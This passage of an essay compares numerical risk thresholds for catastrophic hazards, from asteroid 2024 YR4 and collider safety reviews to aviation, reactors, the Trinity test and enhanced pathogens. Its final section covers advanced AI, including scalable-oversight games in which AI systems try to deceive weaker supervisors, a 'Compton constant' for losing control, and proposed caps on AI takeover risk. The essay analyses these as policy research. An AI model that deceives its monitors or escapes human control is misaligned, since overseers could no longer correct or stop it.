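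By early February, the asteroid met all the conditions for planning a space mission, but SMPAG decided that it was too early for specific recommendations and that it would reconsider in late April or early May. NASA thought that waiting would lose little time. Waiting was a reasonable use of quasi-option value, since better observations were only weeks away, but it left little time to prepare a mission. A NASA analysis found that a reconnaissance mission could in theory have left in December 2025, but the engineer who led the analysis said that nobody could yet prepare one so quickly. *2024 YR4* (2026), a search for the asteroid in old telescope images, notes that the next practical chance to observe it would come in 2028, too late to prepare a mission to deflect it. A trigger for asteroids therefore also has to allow for the time a response takes.

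After astronomers ruled out an Earth impact, the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in 2032 reached 4.3 percent. Borzych notes that neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor lunar impacts. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) observed the asteroid anyway with the James Webb Space Telescope. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* reports that this made the forecast 32 times more precise and showed that the asteroid would pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre. The asteroid was close to where the earlier calculation had placed it, so the 4.3 percent figure had correctly reflected what astronomers knew at the time.

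The asteroid case is less helpful for dangers that grow. The asteroid stayed on the same path, and only people's knowledge of it changed. Waiting for better observations used up preparation time but did not make an impact more likely, whereas waiting two years at the plant quadruples the risk. Nobody earned money from the asteroid, so no company had a reason to argue that it was harmless. The answer also came within weeks, while the plant's owners and critics could disagree for decades about whether a risk of one in 100 billion was correct.

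### Reviews at CERN and duties in law

CERN examined the safety of the Large Hadron Collider twice before switching it on. More work was clearly needed in 1999, when Dar and colleagues regarded their own bounds for its heavy-ion collisions as inadequate, as Kent points out. CERN published a study in 2003 that covered strangelets, black holes and magnetic monopoles (hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole) and found no threat. A second group updated it in 2008, using results from Brookhaven's collider that had not existed in 1999, and reached the same conclusion. A committee of outside scientists that advises CERN's governing council then endorsed the update. This was better than a single clearance, although four of the five people who wrote the 2008 report worked at CERN.

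International trade law includes a duty to review. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary measures, which covers food safety and the health of animals and plants, a country may restrict imports provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient. It must then look for better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. In 1999, after a complaint by the United States, the organisation's appeal body ruled that Japan had failed to do this for its rules on testing imported fruit. The body also held that a reasonable time depends partly on how hard the missing evidence is to obtain.

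In its 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, the European Commission also treated precautionary measures as provisional. It linked their review to scientific progress instead of a fixed date and asked governments to consider who should have to produce the missing evidence.

These rules require governments to review precautions but not permissions, so a government would have to reconsider a ban on the plant's material but could leave an old permit in force. In the Japanese case, an exporting country also had a commercial reason to complain, whereas nobody has a similar financial interest in showing that a permit is out of date. When the danger is growing, it isn't enough to hold reviews only in response to scientific progress, because the plant's output can double ten times without any new discovery. A permit for the plant should therefore expire on a fixed date unless a review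 renews it.

### Assessors with a stake in the answer

According to Johnson, Posner observed that every member of the Brookhaven panel either planned to take part in the collider's experiments or wanted its results for his own research. One member called the safety question "absurd" and said the laboratory's director had to investigate it because ignoring it would have hurt the laboratory's reputation. None of this makes the panel's physics wrong, but the errors Kent found in its report and CERN's all made the collider look safer than the calculations justified.

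The US Department of Energy, which owns the collider, regulates the safety of much of its own work, as its predecessors did. According to Johnson, those predecessors buried radioactive waste in cardboard boxes and let millions of gallons of waste reach groundwater. In the 1990s, the commission that oversees commercial reactors studied whether it should also regulate the department's sites. It concluded that outside regulation would remove the conflict of interest, but the proposal stalled.

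Kent proposes involving experts with no stake in the experiment, and the panel's response to his criticism is some evidence that this works. Complete independence is hard to find, though, and even Kent thanked CERN for financial support. Johnson would let judges review an agency's decisions without deferring to its expertise. Lawsuits against the collider in 1999 and 2000 produced no meaningful review of the risk, so there is little direct evidence of how well judges would do this. Johnson's argument relies mainly on economics and psychology.

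A more modest remedy, used in asteroid monitoring, is to have several teams make the same estimate. The three teams kept their own methods but told one another which observations they trusted. When one calculated a 0.5 percent chance of impact and another 0.99 percent, everyone could see how much the estimate depended on such choices. Caltech's *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (2025), a presentation to the warning network, adds that having several centres protects against one going offline. This was a real danger in January 2025, when wildfires forced most of NASA's analysts to evacuate. However, the teams all relied on the same pool of observations, so they could still have shared an error. For the plant, the government could collect a fee from the company and choose the teams itself, so that no assessor's next contract depended on pleasing the company.

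### Thresholds that move

People may also change the threshold when the risk gets close to it. If they set no limit before seeing the risk estimates, they may be tempted to choose one that the project passes. Brookhaven and CERN had no agreed limit at the start. Kent reports that several people involved in policy there discussed justifying the published bounds by comparison with the natural extinction risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion per year. The main supernova bound, two in a billion per year, would have failed this test, while the most optimistic lunar bound would have passed easily.

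The plant's managers will have their best arguments for raising the threshold when they reach it, because more customers than ever will depend on the material. But when growth is exponential, a higher threshold delays the plant only briefly. If the government raises it tenfold, the plant reaches the new threshold after 3.3 years, and the managers can then make the same request again. In those years, the plant adds nine times as much cumulative risk as in its whole previous history.

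Some changes to a threshold are legitimate. For example, the break-even rule allows a higher risk if the material turns out to cure a common disease. If people agree on limits before anyone proposes an experiment, as Kent recommends, they don't know whose project the limits will block. For an activity already under way, a government could allow changes to the threshold only while the estimate is below the trigger level, and require whoever proposes a change to publish the number of extra expected deaths it would permit. Raising the plant's threshold tenfold would permit 80 expected deaths a year instead of eight. There is little direct evidence that such rules work, and a later government could repeal them, though it would have to do so openly.

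### False alarms and the cost of looking

A good warning system for rare events produces mostly false alarms. If astronomers' estimates are accurate, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that reach a 1 percent chance of impact will miss. So far, such warnings have been rare enough to get attention. Before 2024 YR4, the last comparable case was Apophis in 2004. Its chance of impact reached almost 3 percent, but older images ruled out the impact within days (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*).

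Lower-level alerts, which now occur two or three times a year, may become a problem sooner. Borzych expects two new observatories to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as astronomers find today. If alerts increase in proportion, there will be 20 or 30 a year, and people may stop reading them. But sending fewer alerts has a drawback too. Specialists who study the size and composition of asteroids heard about 2024 YR4 late and missed some of the best chances to observe it.

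The network therefore alerts specialists early, but governments only when the chance of impact reaches 1 percent. It tried the early alert in April 2025 with another asteroid, 2025 FA22, whose chance of impact briefly reached 1 in 8,300. One trial can't show whether specialists will keep paying attention after many alerts.

Alarm fatigue would be a bigger problem with the plant, because the chance of catastrophe within a year is 1 in 80 billion at its trigger level, so almost every closure would look unnecessary afterwards. Whether the risk would have kept growing is therefore a better test of the rule than whether a disaster happened. For example, officials would be right to close the plant early, at 12,500 batches a year, if the company already had orders for 25,000.

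Reviews also require money and experts' time. At least 63 observatories and other facilities contributed more than 500 observations of the asteroid 2024 YR4. NASA also considered using Lucy, a spacecraft on its way to asteroids that share Jupiter's orbit. Lucy might have made the estimate of 2024 YR4's orbit ten times more precise, but at significant cost and risk. Telescopes on the ground could achieve the same improvement within a month, so NASA never made a formal request.

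The government can save money at the plant by reviewing different questions at different intervals. An inspector could count batches every month, while the chemists reconsider the whole safety case every two years or after a surprise. The monthly count would reveal faster growth early. It would also shorten the delay before officials notice that output has passed the trigger, so they could set the trigger higher. The plant could then grow for 5.6 years instead of 3.6 before it had to close, which would give the company a good reason to pay for the inspector.

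## How limits are set for aircraft, reactors and other global catastrophic risks

Aviation has for decades used a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, together with inspections much like those the plant would need. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the limit to the 1960s, when British officials were certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight-hours and estimated that faults in an aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these, which gave a target of one per ten million. Checking every possible fault against a combined total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and divided the target equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion.

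The well-known figure is therefore one share of a risk budget, and it depends on the guess that an aircraft has 100 such failure conditions. If it had 1,000, each could meet the limit while the total risk reached one in a million per hour, the accident rate the officials started from.

The FAA calls a failure that meets the limit "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen in the whole working life of all aircraft of one type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total, and a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per hour would happen 0.09 times on average. The limit is looser for less harmful failures, at about one in ten million per hour for a failure that might kill a few passengers. The most severe category is "multiple fatalities", which means two or more, so the same limit applies to two deaths and 500 deaths.

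An aircraft must do more than meet the numerical probability limit to be approved. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability, and a low calculated probability doesn't count if experience shows that the failure can happen. For some evacuation equipment, the FAA could not define scenarios that would give a meaningful probability, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests.

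The FAA also limits how long a fault can stay hidden. If a backup has failed without anyone noticing, one more failure may be enough to cause a crash, so the chance that the backup has already failed should be no more than one in 1,000. In one of the FAA's examples, a part that fails four times per million hours can go 1,000 hours without a check, so the chance that it has failed unnoticed reaches four in 1,000. Checking it every 250 hours would reduce that to one in 1,000. When a company modifies an aircraft, it must at least assess whether the old safety analysis still applies.

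The limit does not become stricter as the total amount of flying increases. This makes sense when the purpose is to protect each passenger, whose risk per hour does not depend on how many other aircraft are flying.

### Reactors and carcinogens

British nuclear regulation also starts with the risk to an individual. The Health and Safety Executive's 1988 scheme for nuclear power stations classes a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The upper figure was close to a British person's yearly risk of dying on the roads at the time. Operators must also review each site's safety every ten years.

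The conventional American limit for carcinogens is a one-in-a-million chance of cancer over a lifetime. In 1961 Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan, two researchers at the National Cancer Institute, suggested treating a risk of one in 100 million as virtually safe. The Food and Drug Administration proposed that figure in 1973 for drug residues in meat, but settled on one in a million in 1977 because it thought the stricter limit's health gain was too small to justify the added restrictions. The final number was a practical compromise, and neither figure was based on a calculation of how much risk the benefits justified.

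These limits protect people in different positions. Airline passengers choose to fly and benefit from the trip. People living beside a reactor may use its electricity, but few chose to live there, and people who eat contaminated meat usually don't know about the risk. A limit on the risk to the most exposed person stops an operator from putting a few people in great danger for everyone else's benefit.

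The same limit gives strange results for extinction. If the plant had to meet only the nuclear limits for individuals, its risk would count as broadly acceptable for its first 20 years and would not become intolerable until year 28. In year 20, each person's risk of being killed by the plant would be only about one in 2 million, but that would also be the chance of everyone dying in the same event, which amounts to 4,200 expected deaths.

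British regulators recognise part of this problem and set a separate limit and target for nuclear accidents that kill 100 people or more. The limit for a site is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the target is 1 in 10 million. If the expected number of deaths stayed the same for a catastrophe that kills eight billion people, the limit would be about 1 in 8 trillion per year and the target 1 in 800 trillion. That target is close to the 10^−15 that Kent derived from the rules on radioactive waste. The plant would exceed the limit in its first year. Nobody designed the British figures for extinction, but they show that the result depends heavily on whether a regulator extends the limit for one person or the limit for accidents that kill many.

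The law also relies on someone surviving to enforce it. Johnson discusses *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an 1868 English case which held that a person who keeps something dangerous on his land does so "at his peril" and must pay for the damage if it escapes. A global catastrophe would harm everyone, and the owner could not cover the loss by paying afterwards. No one would be left to investigate the accident either, so a limit that is safe enough when people can correct it afterwards may be far too loose for a catastrophe of this kind.

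### The Trinity test

The first atomic bomb test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico in July 1945. *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) traces the fear that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere to a meeting in Berkeley in 1942. The physicist Edward Teller pointed out that nitrogen nuclei in the air could fuse and release energy. If a bomb made the air hot enough, the first reactions might heat the surrounding air and cause more reactions.

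Whether such a fire would spread depends on whether the reactions produce energy faster than the hot air loses it. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates and found that the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, according to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Although they deliberately exaggerated how easily nitrogen reacts, the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains at the temperature where the margin was smallest, roughly 100 billion degrees.

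Real bombs came nowhere near that. Bethe (1946), who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, estimated that the air or water around a bomb reached about one million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even in stars, the main reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel, so they are at least 10^14 times slower than an explosion. The heat around a bomb also escapes almost at once, whereas a star stays hot because it traps nearly all its radiation.

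A figure such as three in a million does not obviously fit this argument. According to Kent, Bethe thought that the necessary conditions could not plausibly arise and that Compton's figure was "far, far too large". In a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Compton had never seen the calculations. Bethe had written in the 1970s that Pearl Buck, the novelist who interviewed Compton in 1959, had completely misunderstood Compton. Kent finds this hard to accept, because Compton apparently never corrected her. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million instead of three in a million, probably by mistake, which would reduce the expected deaths from about 7,000 to 800.

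Buck's article also has Compton saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Taken literally, this rules out any risk, which contradicts a limit of three in a million. If he did weigh the risk against the danger of a Nazi victory, the calculation was out of date by the time of the test, because Germany had surrendered two months before. It was also a bad time to reopen the question. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) recounts that a postponement would have left the president starting negotiations at Potsdam without knowing whether the United States had a working bomb.

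The physical argument is much better than the number because, if ignition is impossible, it stays impossible however many bombs people explode, and nobody has to decide how many expected deaths the war justified. The remaining risk is that the argument is wrong. Konopinski and his colleagues noted a distant possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they called for more work. Bethe answered the general worry by pointing out that the theory was being applied to energies below those of laboratory experiments, where physicists understood it well. He also allowed for the strongest possible resonance, an effect that makes nuclei react much more readily at a particular energy, and the result still fell far short of a chain reaction.

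Bethe expected improved bomb designs to be safe too, but wrote that a new and detailed assessment would be "absolutely essential" before anyone tested one. That condition was sensible, since the Castle Bravo bomb, tested nine years after Trinity, was about 600 times as powerful, and its designers had misjudged one of the reactions inside it.

### Samples from Mars

Rocks brought back from Mars might contain living organisms that could spread on Earth. In 2009 a committee of the US National Research Council judged that the chance of large-scale harm was low but could not be shown to be zero. Nobody can calculate the chance that Martian life exists and is dangerous, so space agencies set a limit on the chance that the sample container leaks, which engineers can estimate.

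In 2012 a panel of the European Science Foundation recommended keeping the chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle 0.01 micrometres across or larger below one in a million. The panel lowered the size from the 0.2 micrometres engineers had previously used because biologists had learned more about tiny viruses and about virus-like particles that carry genes between microbes. It also recommended reviewing both the size and the probability regularly, since a mission takes more than a decade from design to laboratory and knowledge changes during that time.

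A limit on the chance of a leak sets a much lower limit on the chance of catastrophe. If there were a one-in-1,000 chance that a sample contained life, and a one-in-1,000 chance that such life would kill everyone if it escaped, a one-in-a-million chance of a leak would mean a total risk of one in a trillion. Both one-in-1,000 figures are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on knowing them exactly, because a leak-proof container protects people whatever is inside it.

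A containment rule is hard to keep when it becomes inconvenient. NASA quarantined the first astronauts to walk on the Moon, but the recovery team opened their capsule while it floated in the Pacific, so any lunar microbes could already have escaped. The limit also has to apply after landing, including in the laboratory, for as long as a sample might be dangerous.

A limit per mission doesn't account for how many missions there will be. A thousand missions that each met the one-in-a-million limit would together have about a one-in-1,000 chance of a leak. Space agencies once had a better rule for the opposite danger, carrying Earth's microbes to Mars. In the 1960s COSPAR, the international committee that advises on planetary protection, set a total probability of one in 1,000 for the whole period of early exploration and divided it among the countries sending spacecraft. This risk budget allowed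 for growth in the number of missions.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two teams altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The work might help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature, but an altered virus might escape and cause a pandemic. These viruses certainly exist, whereas organisms on Mars may not, and researchers selected them for their ability to spread.

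The United States has alternated between pausing funding for research that could make pathogens more dangerous and weighing the research's risks against its benefits, without adopting a numerical limit. In 2014 the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. In 2017 it replaced the pause with a review of each proposal, in which officials asked whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. A presidential order in May 2025 again suspended federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until a new policy was in place.

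A numerical limit would be hard to apply because researchers disagree about the probability of a pandemic. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby multiplied the rate at which laboratory workers become infected, about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year, by the chance that one infection would start a pandemic. They estimated that each laboratory had between about a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year, with 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, estimated that his own laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. At that rate, even a pandemic that killed a billion people would mean only 0.03 expected deaths a year.

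Much of the difference comes from how much each side trusts the safety measures. Fouchier argued that his laboratory had many more of these measures than the laboratories in the historical record. But safety measures can fail together, as safety valves and software versions can. Johnson cites an incident at a laboratory of the highest safety level, where lightning and a cable damaged during construction combined to shut down the air system that keeps pathogens inside. Aircraft engineers have to look for shared causes like this before they multiply the probabilities of individual failures, and it would be reasonable to demand the same of laboratories.

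Officials can impose a halt without settling a disagreement over a factor of 33 million, and researchers can still do the experiment later. But a halt sacrifices any protection against natural pandemics that the research would have provided, and a halt in American federal funding doesn't bind private companies or other countries.

The case for some kind of limit gets stronger as the research expands. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure of 1 in 1,000 per laboratory per year, ten laboratories working for ten years would have about a 10 percent chance of starting a pandemic. Closing a laboratory ends the risk of a leak from it, but its published methods remain available, and each improvement in genetic engineering lets more people use them. A cap on the number of experiments would therefore limit only part of the risk.

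### Messages to extraterrestrials

Some astronomers want to send powerful radio messages to other stars, while others fear that a hostile civilisation might receive them. No country has set a numerical limit on such messages. *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (Haqq-Misra, 2018) expresses the value of sending a message as the chance that someone detects it, multiplied by the average value of the response, minus the cost of sending. The main problem is that nobody knows whether the average response would be good or bad.

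He argues that no information short of contact can settle this. A moratorium "until we know more" would therefore last until astronomers detected another civilisation, so it would be more honest to call it a ban. He makes a good point about quasi-option value, since decades of research into human societies or distant planets might reveal nothing about how aliens behave.

Haqq-Misra also offers a formal proof that the question is undecidable. He turns it into the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop and which no general method can solve. This doesn't prove the question undecidable, because many easy questions can also be turned into questions about whether some program stops. He would have to show the reverse, that a method for answering his question could also solve the halting problem. His conclusion therefore rests on the informal argument, which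 he credits to an earlier paper by Alan Penny.

Even if that argument is right, a precautionary threshold needs less information than he assumes. Suppose a message has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a civilisation that would otherwise never have noticed the Earth, and such contact has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone. The risk is then one in a billion. If surveys of nearby stars made listeners seem ten times less likely, the risk would fall to one in ten billion, even though we still wouldn't know whether aliens are friendly.

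Haqq-Misra describes three policies for sending messages to extraterrestrial civilisations. "Precautionary malevolence" assumes that contact would be harmful and forbids messages. "Assumed benevolence" allows them, partly because an advanced civilisation could already have noticed the Earth's radio leakage, city lights or atmosphere. "Preliminary neutrality" assigns a value of zero to the response and lets people send messages at their own expense until someone detects a signal. All sending should then stop for a worldwide discussion.

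The third policy's trigger comes too late, because radio messages sent before it cannot be recalled. Senders who pay their own way also cover only the cost of the transmitter. A wealthy enthusiast could easily afford that, while everyone else on Earth would share the danger without having agreed to it.

The argument about existing leakage is stronger, because it concerns how much danger a message adds. If every civilisation able to harm the Earth already knows about it, a message adds no danger. But a focused beam can reach listeners who would miss the leakage, and senders use one mainly because it reaches farther. Haqq-Misra also mentions that nobody has answered the few messages that could have brought a reply by now, but this is very weak evidence because it covers only a handful of nearby stars.

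### Comparison with natural risks

One proposal, which Kent calls the "asteroid test", would set a single limit for all these dangers. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Because people might survive the impact, Kent puts the natural risk of extinction from asteroids at between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year. Under the test, an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is below about one in a billion per year. A stricter version requires it to be far below that. The first version would justify the plant's threshold exactly.

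Kent disagrees with this, though he reports that many thoughtful people find it reasonable. He asks why one distressing risk should justify adding another that people could easily avoid. Everyone now alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, yet an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by saying that these deaths were few compared with natural ones. He adds that the risk from asteroids is not fixed, because people could learn to deflect them.

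Because the limit depends on the background risk, a deflection system that made asteroid impacts ten times less likely would require the plant to cut its output by nine-tenths, although nothing about the plant had changed. The choice of background is also arbitrary. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought the whole natural risk of extinction was probably below 1 in 87,000 per year. Using that as the background could loosen the limit by a factor of more than 10,000. The test also has the splitting problem, because it applies to each activity separately.

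The comparison has some merit when the concern is humanity's long-term future, because a high natural risk leaves less future to lose. But the plant's threshold still allows eight expected deaths a year in the present population, whatever the natural risk.

Natural events are more useful as evidence of how large a new risk is, which the asteroid test does not provide. Stars show what happens to nitrogen and hydrogen at high temperatures, just as cosmic rays provided a test of the collisions at Brookhaven. Meteorites from Mars have been landing on Earth for billions of years, which suggests that Martian rocks are not usually deadly. This kind of evidence is weaker when the natural event differs from the new activity. Most meteorites spend a very long time exposed to radiation in space, while a sample capsule would protect its contents and deliver them within a few years.

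### The limits side by side

The table compares the limits and the reasons for them. The figures for aircraft, nuclear sites and carcinogens are working standards. The figure for Trinity is Compton's reported view, and the one for Mars is a recommendation.

| Hazard | Limit | Unit | Basis | Expected to grow? | Review required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems | 1 in a billion | Flight-hour, for each catastrophic failure condition | Share of a past accident rate | Yes, with flying hours | Yes, after modifications |
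| British nuclear sites | 1 in 10,000 | Year, for a member of the public | Limit per person | Yes, if equipment ages | Yes, every ten years |
| Carcinogens in American food | 1 in a million | Lifetime, for a highly exposed consumer | Limit per person | Yes, with the number of chemicals | No fixed schedule |
| Trinity test | 3 in a million | One test | Benefit in wartime; separately, a physical argument | Only if new designs weaken the argument | No, but Bethe urged it for new designs |
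| Mars samples | 1 in a million | Mission, for release of one particle | Containment | Yes, with the number of missions | Recommended |
| Enhanced pathogens | None | None | Benefit against risk, or a halt | Yes, with laboratories and knowledge | For each proposal, under the 2017 US policy |
| Messages to extraterrestrials | None | None | Proposed ban, or no restriction | Yes, as sending gets cheaper | No |
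| Any artificial extinction risk (asteroid test) | 1 in a billion | Year | Natural background | Depends on the activity | No |

Enhanced pathogens are the closest match to the plant. The danger grows with the number of laboratories and with what they publish, a single escape could be impossible to reverse, and waiting makes control harder. The match is imperfect because a pandemic would probably leave survivors who could learn from it. Reviewing each proposal separately has the same flaw as a per-batch limit.

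Messages to extraterrestrials are just as hard to take back, and more people will be able to send them as equipment improves. Their risk may level off if the likely listeners already know about the Earth, but nothing comparable limits the plant's risk. Mars samples become riskier with each mission, but missions are rare and expensive, so officials have years to revise the rules between them. The Trinity test resembles the plant only in what was at stake, because the physicists had an argument that igniting the atmosphere was impossible, and repeating the test did not weaken that argument.

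Aircraft and reactors have the firmest review requirements, even though people remain after an accident to investigate and correct mistakes. Nobody has to renew a permit to send a message to other stars. Regulators learned to require reviews largely from accidents, but for a catastrophe that nobody survives, they would have to require them before the first one happens.

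## Thresholds proposed for advanced AI

Artificial intelligence may become more dangerous partly by speeding up its own development, because companies use AI models to do much of the work of building better ones. If a model became more capable than people and pursued goals its developers never intended, people might permanently lose control of it. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

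AI is now the most discussed catastrophic risk that people expect to grow, and the discussion is largely about thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to say at what point severe risks from their models would be intolerable. Not everyone expects the danger to grow quickly. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* accepts that AI research is on its way to being automated, but finds it less clear how much automation will speed up progress or create severe risks, and still recommends some preparation.

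In an earlier proposal, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wanted safeguards in place before a "hard takeoff", a sudden rise to greater-than-human intelligence, was "even remotely possible". He thought the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had taken a tiny but real risk when he first switched on Eurisko, a program that improved its own rules. Physicists had at least investigated whether the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere, but as far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had treated Eurisko as a risk.

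"Remotely possible" is too vague to work as a threshold, but Yudkowsky also proposed a numerical trigger. If a program normally made 1,000 improvements to itself a day, it should alert its programmers and shut down if it made 50,000 in 24 hours. It should check the count after every improvement, because it could change a lot within an hour. Like counting batches at the plant, this doesn't require estimating a probability. Yudkowsky admitted that the trigger would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few very large improvements.

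### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm of a given severity. A capability threshold specifies an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safety measures a developer must have in place once its AI system has that ability. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, because they can test what a model can do more reliably than they can estimate how likely it is to cause a disaster.

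*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps the steps by which a capability could lead to harm, and works out how capable a model would have to be for the risk to exceed that limit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly risk is 1 in 10,000. If a company may add at most another 1 in 10,000, it can't release a model that more than doubles each group's chance. The capability threshold could then be a doubling of novices' success rate in a test. If the company could reliably keep the model away from nine of the ten groups, it could raise the threshold to an elevenfold increase.

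Without the first step, a company knows that a capability could cause harm but not how likely the harm is, so its threshold may be far too strict or far too loose. A risk threshold also lets people compare different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, and put their safety efforts where they matter most. If a company has to commit to a limit in advance, it can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

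It can still produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking a different assessor about each step, such as designing a weapon, acquiring the materials and releasing it. This makes it harder to aim for a particular total, but the assessors' probabilities can be multiplied only if each assessor assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

Other industries don't offer an obvious limit to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The period matters too, because a limit on harm within 12 months fits the business year but would not cover a weapon that took several years to develop.

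Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds should inform decisions for now but not settle them, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. That is sensible for weapons, where analysts can at least study how many groups have tried to make them and why they failed. It is harder to apply to a loss of control, because there are no past cases to study. The claim that a capability would lead to catastrophe therefore rests almost entirely on an argument that may be wrong.

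### Why AI is harder to assess than an aircraft

OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises a discussion at the 2025 AI Action Summit between AI developers and experts from the nuclear and aviation industries. Participants doubted that anyone could set a limit for AI like aviation's one in a billion per flight-hour. AI systems are new and change constantly, there is little data on past accidents, and people use the same system for so many purposes that its possible harms are hard to list.

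Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. This is a good reason to start early with AI, but the risks can't be estimated in the same way. Reactor analysts could combine the measured failure rates of pumps and valves. An AI model has no separate parts whose failure rates could be combined into a probability of losing control.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that aviation and nuclear regulators compare a risk with a fixed limit, while many AI developers assess "marginal risk", the amount a new model adds to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. If each new model is allowed to be 10 percent riskier than the last, ten releases can all pass and together multiply the risk by about 2.6.

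### The Compton constant

Some researchers want developers to calculate the risk despite these difficulties. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and two colleagues at MIT proposed that companies estimate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of an extremely powerful AI. The name refers to Arthur Compton and the Trinity test.

Their model covers one method of control, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. They gave each system a rating like a chess player's, on a scale where a 400-point advantage means odds of winning of about ten to one. AI models then played four games in which one side tried to deceive the other. They used the results to estimate how skill at deceiving and at catching deception changes with general ability. They also considered chains of supervision, in which each system helps supervise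 a slightly stronger one.

The best chain succeeded 52 percent of the time in a debating game against a system 400 points stronger than the first supervisor. Its success rate was 13.5 percent in Mafia (a party game about finding hidden traitors), 10 percent when looking for deliberate flaws in computer code, and 9 percent in a war game. Tegmark has put the Compton constant above 90 percent.

The games can't establish that figure, because they measure only how often supervision fails when a system is trying to deceive, and the result depends on the game and on the assumed gap in ability. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that a real system would try to escape, a 90 percent failure rate would mean a 9 percent chance of losing control, which is still 30,000 times Compton's reported limit of three in a million. The model is therefore more useful for showing that a strict limit can't be met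 than for determining whether the risk is 9 percent or 90 percent.

### One percent per company per month

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a legal cap on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk over a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. As an example, the group suggests a limit of 1 percent existential risk per company per month.

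The example covers the transition from an AI that can fully automate coding to one that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. AI Futures Project assumes that regulation could reduce that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. A 40 percent chance corresponds to a total hazard of 0.51, or 0.17 for each of three companies. For each company, that is 1 percent a month for 17 months. If regulation stretched the transition to 30 months, the average would be about 0.6 percent a month.

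The cap of 1 percent a month is ten million times as high as a limit of one in a billion per month. If a takeover killed everyone, the cap would allow each company 80 million expected deaths a month. AI Futures Project itself calls the 1 percent figure "enormously high" and contrasts it with aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. One percent a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, or about 14,000 times aviation's limit. The possible loss is also vastly greater than in a plane crash.

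The main argument for such a high cap is that a lower one might not make the world safer. Suppose a limit of one in a billion stopped American companies, and a Chinese company then built the same system with a 75 percent risk. A cap that led to a 40 percent risk would have been better. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, so the United States could slow down for a while but not indefinitely. Even 1 percent might be hard to achieve, because a company would need plans for a model that turned out to be much more capable than expected, and assessors would need to trust the company to follow them.

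This reasoning supports the cap as the best that one country can do alone, and it would no longer apply if the other country accepted similar limits. AI Futures Project would tighten the cap if China regulated its companies and relax it if China accelerated. Relaxing it is dangerous, because each country could cite the other's speed as a reason to raise its own limit. An international agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time, which would justify a much lower cap.

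A cap on each company's risk also has the splitting problem. Three companies that stayed at the limit for a year would together have a 30 percent chance of causing a takeover, and ten would have a 70 percent chance. To limit the total risk, the government would need a risk budget for the whole industry.

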